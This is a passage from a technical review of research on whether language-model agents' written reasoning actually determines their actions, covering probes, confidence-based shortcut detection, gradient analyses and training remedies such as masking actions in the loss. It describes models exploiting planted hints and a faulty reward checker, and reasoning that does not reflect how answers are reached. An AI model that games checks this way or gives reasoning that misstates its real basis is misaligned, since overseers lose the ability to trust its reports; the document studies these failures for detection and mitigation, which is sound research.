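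Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested for this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by training two probes at the same position, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer. The main task was a synthetic puzzle with several candidates. They kept only the runs that ended in the right answer, and placed the probes just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it hadn't already named the right one. The next candidate and the final answer were therefore always different.

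| Model | Next candidate | Guessing | Final answer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

(Guessing works slightly better for the next candidate because it is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer option.) To compare the probes fairly, Han and colleagues subtract the guessing rate from each score. For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

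(96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) ≈ 70 points

in favour of the next candidate. The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, the probe got it right 18.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Four tokens before, it was at 39.3%, and one token before, at 85.7%.

The final-answer probe might have been too weak. To check, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the probe's score on Qwen3.5-4B from 22.1% to 31.7%, so the probe could detect a fairly weak signal of that kind. But the model may represent its answer in some other way, and this check doesn't show whether the probe could detect that.

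They also found the opposite result in one case. Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and they probed every point in the trace where the next option it mentioned wasn't its final answer. At one middle layer, the final-answer probe was 63 points above its baseline, while the next-option probe was only 23 points above. Even before the model had mentioned any option, the final-answer probe was 40 points above the baseline. The next word can't explain this result. However, they had changed the model, task, type of probe and choice of positions all at once, and an attempt to separate the effects of these changes failed because some of the probes didn't train properly.

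So an evaluator has to test for this problem in each new setting. It fully affects Mendi and Bent's two highest scores, which come from positions right next to the decision. It matters less for Esakkiraja and colleagues' first probe, which comes before any reasoning, when the model is about to start a trace rather than name a tool. The missing text baseline is the bigger concern for that probe.

Han and colleagues also tried steering, but it didn't change the answer in any of 400 cases, even when applied where the model writes its answer, so they draw no conclusion from it. In a more exploratory test, they replaced the model's internal state just before it named one candidate with its state from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. Evidently, changing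 which candidate a model is about to mention can have little effect on its final answer. For an agent, it makes sense to train a second probe to predict the next command the trace mentions, and to be suspicious of any "decision" that changes along with those mentions.

### Deciding first can work better

Another way to control when an action is settled is to have the model act first and explain afterwards. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation written after an action can't have influenced it.

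*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two orders in models that control cars and robots using camera images and text. In the main driving task, the model chooses a direction. Its choices are scored with F1, which combines the share of right choices the model finds with the share of its choices that are right. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Order when tested | F1 |
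|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Action only | 73.49 |
| Reasoning first | Reasoning first | 72.14 |
| Action first | Action first | 74.50 |
| Half of each | Reasoning first | 71.71 |
| Half of each | Action first | 74.04 |

The models in the second and third rows differ in training as well as output order, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order. The last two rows are a better comparison because they come from the same trained model, which did 2.3 points better when it chose the action first.

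This happened even though the model used its reasoning. When the researchers replaced the trace with a fixed one that didn't match the scene, F1 fell from 72.14 to 11.84. When they kept the model's own trace but randomly reversed the directions in it, F1 fell to 16.80. In a second task, plotting a path, the mismatched trace only raised the average error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. Perhaps a trace affects an action more when it practically names the action, as in the earlier example of an agent that copies a recommendation.

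So the reasoning strongly influenced the direction, yet the model did better without it. An evaluator who finds that an agent settles its actions before reasoning shouldn't assume that the agent would improve if it decided after reasoning.

Reasoning first did help in other cases. It raised a weaker starting model's F1 in the driving task from 63.73 to 68.89. Concise, better-organised traces brought the stronger model to 73.85, slightly above the version without reasoning. On robot manipulation tasks, success rose from 62.0% without reasoning to 67.1% when the reasoning came first and 69.2% when the action came first. Lin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning can be more useful as training material than as a step before each action.

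The driving data are proprietary, and all the tasks are short. A household agent may need a multi-step plan. An explanation written after one action could still guide the next if it stays in the prompt.

### Measure confidence after each step of reasoning

Probes need access to activations and enough past responses to train on. A simpler way to follow a decision is to stop the reasoning after each step, make the model answer, and measure its confidence in that answer. With no reasoning, the answer would be the prompt action from the earlier comparison.

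Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, turn this into a test for shortcuts called CONFLENS. After each step, they close the trace, open the answer and look at the model's probabilities for the next token. They measure confidence as

C = Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of token *i*. This is the entropy with its sign reversed. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token, and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out. A model can be very confident in this sense and still be wrong.

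Suppose there are only four possible answers. If they are equally likely, C is −1.39. If one has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, C is −0.94. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, C is −0.17. Here are two invented traces with four steps each.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles early | −0.94 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.17 | about −0.3 |
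| Settles late | −1.39 | −1.39 | −0.94 | −0.17 | about −1.0 |

Both end with the same confidence, but the one that settles early has an area under the curve closer to zero. The area is calculated with straight lines between the points and the length of the trace set to 1. CONFLENS flags a response as a possible shortcut if this area is above a threshold.

To test the method, Zhang and colleagues needed cases where they knew the model had taken a shortcut, so they planted hints in maths and code problems. In one setting, the prompt presents the right answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In another, the hint is less obvious (for example, the question's number is the answer to a maths problem), and the model learns to use it during reinforcement learning. In both settings, a response counts as a shortcut case if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it.

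The last setting has no hint in the prompt. The program that scores answers during training has a loophole that makes it accept any maths answer divisible by 5 or any code answer that contains a "2". A response is a shortcut case if it passes this faulty check but fails the correct one.

These are the AUROCs for telling shortcut cases from the others, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

| Planted shortcut | Maths | Code |
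|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.784 | 0.637 |
| Hidden hint | 0.874 | 0.774 |
| Faulty scoring | 0.904 | 0.773 |

(A second table in the paper gives 0.928 for faulty scoring in maths with this model, and 0.904 for Qwen3-4B, so one figure may have ended up in the wrong place.)

The maths scores are good, but a score of 0.637 means that the method picks out the shortcut case from a random pair only about 64% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores in code to longer answers, which make the model's confidence harder to estimate from a single point. Detection was also harder at checkpoints where the model had only begun to use the hint, which is when a developer would most like to catch the shortcut.

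Sampling eight answers after each step and measuring how often they agree did somewhat better on two of the three maths settings (0.923 and 0.941), but a related eight-sample method took about ten times as long as CONFLENS. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number was unreliable, with scores from 0.330 to 0.763.

The definition of a shortcut case is appealing because it depends on what the model can do without the hint, not on how its reasoning sounds. But with only one attempt with the hint and one without, a case can meet the definition by chance. A model that ignores the hint and solves a problem half the time will be right with the hint and wrong without it in a quarter of cases. Several attempts per version would fix this. The definition also misses cases where the model uses the hint on a problem it could have solved anyway.

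### Easy steps also settle early

Zhang and colleagues didn't test agents, and their method would need changes before it could be used on them. It measures confidence in the first token of the answer, but many commands in ALFWorld start with the same word. An agent that gives "go" a high probability but spreads its probability evenly over the possible destinations would look almost certain. It would be better to compute the probability of each complete command on the action list, as Che and colleagues did, and measure how concentrated those probabilities are.

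The bigger difficulty is that an agent can have good reasons to be sure early, as it does when it holds an egg at an open microwave. This is rarely a problem with the planted hints, because the shortcut cases are ones where the model failed without the hint. Those problems were mostly hard for the model, so its early confidence needed some explanation other than the problem being easy.

In a household task, most of the early confidence could come from easy steps. Suppose 60 of 100 steps are easy, 35 are hard and 5 involve a shortcut. If the agent settles early on all the easy and shortcut steps, a perfect detector of early confidence would flag 65 steps, and only 5 of them (about 8%) would be shortcuts. We therefore can't use a high AUROC on planted hints to estimate how many false alarms the detector would raise on an agent.

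Removing a suspected cue helps to distinguish actions read off the prompt from actions changed by reasoning. The evaluator takes a step where the agent settles early, removes or replaces the cue, and measures again how early the action settles. This works for a source tag that has come to trigger searches, or for an example that resembles the task.

| What happens without the cue | Likely explanation |
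|---|---|
| The agent still settles early on a good action | The step is easy, or the agent has another direct route |
| It settles later, but still on a good action | The cue saved some work that the reasoning can do |
| It chooses a bad action | It depended on the cue |

A model doesn't need a professor's hint to solve a maths problem, so removing the hint is a fair test. An action list, however, also contains information that the agent can legitimately use. Before calling a failure a shortcut, the evaluator should keep that information and remove only what gives away the action, for instance by describing the objects and command formats in ordinary sentences.

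## Weaken the shortcut in training and check the result

If these tests point to a prompt shortcut, a developer can change the training and rerun the tests. Liu and colleagues changed the training by leaving the action out of the loss on some examples, an idea that came from their account of what happens inside the model when it trains on actions. Most scores went up, but it is less clear why.

### How training on actions could favour the prompt

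When a model writes an action, its attention heads look back over everything that came before. A head gives each earlier token *i* a weight α_i, and the weights add up to 1. It also turns the token's activations h_i into a second list of numbers, its value v_i, by multiplying them by a matrix of learned weights, W_V. The head's output is the weighted sum

o = Σ α_i v_i

The loss *L* on an action token is high when the model gives the recorded token a low probability. To reduce it, training calculates how *L* would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output *o*. The value v_i enters that output multiplied by α_i, so

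∂L/∂v_i = α_i δ

A token that gets twice as much attention therefore gets twice as much gradient. Since v_i = W_V h_i, the gradient for the matrix is a sum over all the earlier tokens, which Liu and colleagues split into two parts:

∂L/∂W_V = Σ_prompt α_i δ h_iᵀ + Σ_trace α_i δ h_iᵀ

Suppose that when the agent writes its command at the microwave, an attention head puts 50% of its weight on the action list, 30% on the rest of the prompt and 20% on the trace. The prompt then gets 80% of the weight. If something in the prompt already predicts the command, training mostly strengthens the model's use of it, and strengthens its use of the trace less.

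The real figures are close to that. Averaged over all layers and heads, nearly 80% of the attention during action prediction went to the prompt. Liu and colleagues also measured gradients directly, by calculating the loss on the action tokens alone and then the size of the gradient at every earlier token. The prompt accounted for about 73% of the total gradient size in ALFWorld, 77 to 79% in ScienceWorld and 83 to 85% in BFCL, with little difference between the 4B, 8B and 14B models.

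### The prompt's share is large partly because the prompt is long

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has 1,000 tokens and its trace has 100. If the prompt gets 73% of the gradient, each prompt token gets 0.073% on average, while each trace token gets 0.27%, about 3.7 times as much. At that share, the average trace token gets more than the average prompt token whenever the prompt is more than 2.7 times as long as the trace (73/27). At BFCL's share, the prompt would have to be more than about 5 times as long.

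Liu and colleagues deliberately report totals because they see the length of the prompt as part of the problem. That is reasonable if the question is where most of the signal goes. But they also claim that the prompt receives more attention than its length would imply, because more than half of the tokens with the highest attention are in the prompt. They need the actual lengths to support this claim. In the invented example, the prompt has 91% of the tokens, so it would have about 91% of the top positions if attention didn't depend on which side a token was on. A figure of 60% would therefore mean that attention was strongly skewed towards the trace.

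Adding up the sizes of gradients can also exaggerate the prompt's effect, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel out. If the prompt has a thousand gradients of size 1 that point in random directions, their sum has a size of only about √1000, or 32. If the trace has a hundred random gradients of size 3.7, their sum has a size of about 37. In this extreme case, the trace would change the model slightly more than the prompt, despite having only 27% of the summed sizes. Real gradients won't be random, but the shares alone don't show how much they cancel.

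The split between prompt and trace also doesn't match the split between the direct route and reasoning. The activations at a trace token already carry information from the prompt, because the model computed them with the prompt in its context. A prompt token's measured gradient, in turn, includes its effect on the action through those trace activations. The agent may also look at the action list only to copy the exact wording of a command it has chosen through reasoning, which would produce a lot of attention to the prompt without any shortcut.

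The derivation covers only the values. Training also changes how much attention each token gets, which depends on other matrices, and it changes the layers between the attention heads. The measured gradients include all of these effects but don't separate them. All tokens share the same W_V, so an update that comes mostly from the prompt also changes the values computed from the trace.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) tested a similar measure, the prompt's share of the gradient, on two reasoning models. They used science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The prompt's share of the gradient was lower for Qwen3-8B, as expected for the model that acknowledged the hint more often.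 However, a comparison of two models is weak evidence, and another of their measures, how far the answer shifts when the reasoning is hidden from the model, ranked the two in the wrong order.

For agents, Liu and colleagues report only one value of the prompt's share of the gradient per model and environment, so their results don't show whether training changed it. Measuring the share at successive checkpoints, with the same prompts and traces each time, would be more informative. If training on actions strengthens the direct route from prompt to action, the prompt's share should rise.

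### Leave some actions out of the loss

The remedy is simple enough to add to most training programs:

1. Choose 30% of the training examples at random.
2. On those examples, train the model to reproduce the reasoning trace but ignore errors in the action. Keep the loss on the opening action tag, so that the model still learns when to stop reasoning and act.
3. On the other 70%, train on both the trace and the action as usual.

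For an example in the first group, the loss is

L = −Σ M(t) log p(y_t | p, y_<t)

Here *p* is the prompt, y_t is the response token at position *t*, and y_<t is the response tokens before it. M(t) is 1 for tokens in the trace and 0 for tokens in the action. If the egg episode were in this group, the model would learn to write that the microwave is open and empty, but it would get no credit for heating the egg.

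Liu and colleagues did the same in reinforcement learning with 30% of the samples, leaving the advantages unchanged. Training on a successful attempt from that group makes its reasoning more likely, but not its commands.

The derivation doesn't fully explain why masking should help. The loss on actions teaches a model to read actions off the prompt, but it also teaches the model to follow its trace. Masked examples train neither route, and on the other examples the prompt still gets the same share of the training signal as before. So masking reduces the training of both routes without obviously changing the balance between them.

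Training less on actions could still change the balance indirectly. The loss on actions now counts for only 70% as much relative to the loss on reasoning, so the reasoning traces may improve. Or a model may quickly learn to carry out the command its trace recommends, but need many more examples to memorise which commands go with which prompts. Training less on actions would then mostly hurt the memorising. Neither explanation has been tested, so the remedy has to be judged by its results.

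### The scores mostly rise, even on familiar tasks

This table shows the scores for Qwen3-8B without reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues don't say whether the scores come from in-domain tasks, out-of-domain tasks or both.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, masked | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
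| FRODO | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| DPO, masked | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model to make a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. Here, the rejected response came from a different prompt, chosen at random. FRODO, the method that trains separate models to reason and to answer, also uses DPO.

Masking raised the fine-tuned model's score in all three environments, but FRODO still did better in ScienceWorld and BFCL. Combining masking with DPO gave the best results, scoring 5 or 6 points higher than DPO alone in each environment. This suggests that masking does something DPO doesn't.

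The reinforcement learning results do separate the two kinds of task. Each cell shows the score with ordinary GRPO, then with masking.

| Model and environment | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 0.82 → 0.83 | 0.44 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.86 → 0.89 |
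| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| Qwen3-8B, BFCL | 0.74 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.69 |

Out-of-domain scores rose in all six cases, by an average of 4.3 points. In-domain scores rose in five, by an average of 2.2 points. A prompt shortcut works on tasks like those in training, so weakening one should help mainly on unfamiliar tasks. The ALFWorld results fit this pattern, but in ScienceWorld the gains were about the same on both kinds of task, which looks more like a general improvement in training.

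Each of these scores is an average of three runs, without error bars. A test of different masking shares gives a rough idea of the noise. The first row here is the ordinary fine-tuning from the earlier table.

| Share of examples masked | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
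| 70% | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

In ScienceWorld and BFCL, the score drops at 50% and recovers at 70% for no obvious reason, so differences of 2 or 3 points may well be chance. The 2-point gain in ScienceWorld is therefore weak evidence, but the gain in ALFWorld is at least 5 points at every share, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The 30% setting is also the best or joint best in every column. If Liu and colleagues chose it based on these scores, the reported gains are a little too high. Averaged over the four shares, the gains are about 6 points in ALFWorld, 1 in ScienceWorld and 3 in BFCL.

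The amount of masking matters surprisingly little. Masking 10% of the examples gives 6 of the 8 points gained in ALFWorld, even though it leaves 90% of the training on actions in place. If training on actions builds the shortcut, masking 70% should weaken it far more than masking 10%. Perhaps it does, but the agent also gets less practice at acting, which cancels the added benefit. The scores alone can't show whether this happens, but running the tests for reliance on the prompt at each masking share could.

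### Do the agents use their reasoning more?

Liu and colleagues repeated two of those tests with the 30% setting. The first was the CoT-minus-prompt gap, which had stayed flat under ordinary training. With masking, the gap was generally larger in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, but the changes in BFCL were mixed. They call this evidence supportive but not definitive.

A larger gap could mean only that the prompt actions got worse. In the invented example of the late checkpoint, reasoning repaired 40% of wrong prompt actions and spoiled 2.9% of right ones. If masking lowered that agent's prompt accuracy from 70% to 60% and changed nothing else, the gap would grow from 10 points to about 14, because reasoning would have more mistakes to repair. But accuracy after reasoning would fall from 80% to about 74%.

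If the gap and the CoT score both rise on the same tasks, worse prompt actions can't explain it. Reasoning must be fixing a larger share of failures or spoiling a smaller share of successes. The ALFWorld results seem to show both rising, which makes them the best evidence that masking works as Liu and colleagues intended.

Masking gives the agent less practice at writing commands, so more of its prompt actions may be malformed. This is another reason to report the share that are valid.

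In the second test, which used conflicting traces, the rate at which masked agents kept their prompt action no longer rose during training. Liu and colleagues infer that the performance gain comes mainly from reasoning that changes the action, but the test can't show that. They report the test at only one truncation ratio, 0.1, and without a matching test that uses correct traces, they can't rule out that masked agents are just more likely to follow any trace.

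### Simpler explanations for the gain

Masking 30% of the actions also reduces the amount of training on actions. Five passes through the data with masking provide as much of that training as three and a half passes without it. If the ordinary model had begun to overfit by the fifth pass, stopping earlier might have helped as much as masking. Liu and colleagues already have checkpoints from throughout training, so it would take very little extra work to compare the masked model with an ordinary one after three or four passes.

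They also have no control that masks other tokens. Suppose the average trace has 100 tokens and the average action 8. Masking the action in 30% of examples removes only about 2% of the tokens the model trains on. A control could mask 8 random trace tokens in the same examples. If scores rose as much, the benefit would come from a slightly noisier or lighter training signal rather than from masking actions in particular.

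A third comparison would keep every action but multiply its loss by 0.7, which on average gives actions the same total weight as masking does. If masking still did better, its advantage would come at least partly from never training the model on the right command for some prompts. That would suggest memorising is the problem.

The results in BFCL also fit the explanation poorly. Its prompts get the largest share of the gradient, so masking ought to help most there. In reinforcement learning, the 8B model did have its largest out-of-domain gain in BFCL, at 6 points, but the 4B model gained 3 points there and 8 in ALFWorld. In supervised fine-tuning, the gain was 4 points in BFCL and 8 in ALFWorld. Liu and colleagues suggest that BFCL's structured prompts and narrower choice of actions leave less room for masking to change the balance. That may be true, but it also means the prompt's share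 of the gradient doesn't predict where masking will work.

### Models may skip reasoning that is unreliable

A different account of the direct route comes from Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*. They trained very small language models, with three layers, on arithmetic where every step is known. A typical line is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

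The first part is the prompt, the second is the reasoning and the last is the answer. Answers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers then corrupted some training lines by putting a random number in the prompt or the reasoning, but kept the correct answer. If the reasoning contains 20 − 19, a model that follows it will answer 1, and a model that answers directly from the prompt will give 96.

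In one experiment, researchers corrupted 10% of the reasoning steps but only 1% of the prompts. The model first learned to follow the reasoning, which made it right about 90% of the time. Then, for a while, its answers were uncertain whenever the reasoning and the prompt conflicted. Finally, it used the prompt instead of the reasoning, and its accuracy rose to about 99%. When the researchers reversed the two error rates, the model kept following the reasoning.

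This prompt has only five tokens and the reasoning has three, so a model can learn a direct route even from a short prompt. Which route the model used depended on whether the prompt or the reasoning predicted the answer better, and on how difficult each route was. When the data had no errors, both routes would have worked perfectly, but the model followed the reasoning because that required one operation instead of two. When Wang and colleagues made the prompt harder to solve directly, it took more errors in the reasoning before the model switched to the direct route.

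They also looked for shortcuts within the prompt. In another version, answers wrap around at 38 and the last operation multiplies by a number *c* from the prompt. If *c* is 0, the answer is always 0, and if *c* is 19, it is 0 half of the time. On such problems, the models relied less on the reasoning step. (One sentence in the main text gives the opposite direction for one of the measures, but it conflicts with the figure's caption and with two other measures in the appendix.)

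An agent may find it easier to choose the obvious command from a list than to work out what a hundred words of reasoning imply. Even a successful run by GPT-5.4 can contain reasoning that has little to do with the next action. If this is right, the developer should remove training examples whose reasoning doesn't support the action. One way to find them is to hide the prompt and have another model guess the action from the reasoning alone.

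Longer training also favoured skipping the reasoning, which fits the finding that agents' later checkpoints are harder to sway. But these models were tiny, had a single reasoning step and weren't trained with reinforcement learning. Even the final stage a model reached could change with the random seed. The study shows that a direct route can arise this way, but we don't know how often it does in agents.

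### More targeted remedies

Liu and colleagues choose the masked examples at random. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, try to find the examples that teach the shortcut. Their method, SART, gives each example a score based on two signs. The first is *A*, which measures how well the example's gradient lines up with the gradient on a separate validation set. The second is *R*, the share of the example's gradient that comes from answer tokens. With their settings, the score and the resulting weight in training are

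S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

w = exp(−3S)

An example with *A* = 0.1 and *R* = 0.8 has a score of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it gets about 22% of its normal weight. SART also edits the gradients of suspicious examples. Among other changes, it halves the part that comes from answer tokens when *R* is high, which is similar to masking some of the actions.

The test tasks contained planted shortcuts. In one, the model had to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10, but 70% of the training examples followed a simpler rule, that the first number is at least 5. Averaged over three such tasks, SART raised accuracy from 68.8% to 92.5% where the shortcut agreed with the right answer, and from 19.4% to 87.9% where it didn't. Reweighting examples alone or editing gradients alone raised accuracy to only about 40% where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

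These are big improvements, but the method relied heavily on a validation set in which every example followed the true rule, which guided training toward that rule. An obvious control would be to add those 500 examples to the training data. To use the method on an agent, the developer would first need a set of tasks where the suspected shortcut fails, such as tasks with renamed actions.

The model was also tiny, with 3.2 million parameters, and the paper's reported results are inconsistent. For the same three main settings, a table of hyperparameters gives 87.6% and 74.2% instead of 92.5% and 87.9%. The gradient editing also removes the part of an example's gradient that lies along the validation gradient whenever *A* is below 0.3. That makes sense when *A* is negative, but when *A* is between 0 and 0.3, it removes the part that would have helped.

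Jia and colleagues target the direct connection between prompt and answer during reinforcement learning. In one version, answer tokens can't attend to the prompt while the model updates its weights. In another, they can, but no gradient flows back along those connections. The second version fits the diagnosis of prompt-heavy gradients better than masking does, because it keeps the training signal that reaches the action through the trace.

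They tested these and two related methods on arithmetic with hints, code repair with tests that a model could cheat, and maths. The methods mainly made shortcut use more visible in the models' reasoning. In some settings, the models also became less likely to follow a wrong hint. Greater visibility doesn't by itself change behaviour, since an agent that openly states its reliance on a bad cue still acts on it.

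*CASE* (2026) almost reverses Liu and colleagues' remedy. It adds examples whose reasoning leads to a different answer and trains only on the answer tokens in those examples, so the model learns to follow the reasoning. At inference, it blocks the answer from attending to the instruction. The contrast suggests that training on answers needn't strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer if the examples reward following the reasoning.

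Blocking the prompt would be risky for an agent, though. The agent could no longer see the history directly when choosing its command, so it would be less able to catch a mistake in its own trace. It might also get an object's name wrong unless the trace had copied it exactly.

### Shortcuts in the data can spoil the reasoning

A developer can also fix the data without changing the training method. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, studied questions about what characters in a story believe, such as where one person thinks another will look for a banana. They asked a language model to suggest simple rules that might predict the answers, turned each rule into a program and counted how often it was right. They classed a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 points.

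Four of the eight datasets checked had shortcuts. In ExploreToM, two rules that don't consider what the characters know answered 87% of the questions. For questions about a room, the first rule chooses the only room the story mentions or emphasises. For questions about a container, the second chooses the last container mentioned.

They then trained Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM in three ways and tested them on another dataset, Hi-ToM. These are the results for the 7B model, in percent.

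| Training | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 95.8 | 34.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 94.3 | 35.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 96.1 | 34.0 |

All three methods gave excellent scores in-domain but made the model worse elsewhere. Requiring it to reason did almost nothing to prevent this. The drop on Hi-ToM shows that habits from ExploreToM don't carry over. But Hi-ToM is a poor measure of how well the models understand beliefs, because it has its own shortcut, which is enough to answer about 95% of its questions.

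The reasoning also got worse. A judge model's rating of its logical consistency fell from 4.5 out of 10 before the reinforcement learning to 1.0 after it, while the rating for "faithfulness" rose from 3.2 to 9.8. In this study, faithfulness means that the reasoning doesn't invent events, which is easy when the reasoning is little more than an answer copied from the story. An evaluator who looked only at that rating would have thought the reasoning had greatly improved.

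On data without known shortcuts, the same kind of reinforcement learning had the opposite effect. After training on a dataset called OpenToM, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 89.1%, and its rating for logical consistency rose from 4.2 to 8.3. Its scores on two other datasets rose from 67.5% to 70.4% and from 62.0% to 71.0%. The datasets differ in other ways, but these results are a good reason to check the data for shortcuts before changing the loss. For agents, a developer could check the data using the rules that predict an action from the goal, the history or the action list, then add more steps where those rules fail.

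Known shortcuts would also allow a much clearer test of masking. Nobody knows exactly which shortcut the agents learned in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so a higher score can't show that masking weakened it. An evaluator could start with the source tag that taught an agent to search the web during maths problems, and repeat that training with the loss on tool calls masked in 30% of the samples. If masking weakens the direct route, the tag should have a clearly smaller effect, and the agent should still learn to search when a question needs it.
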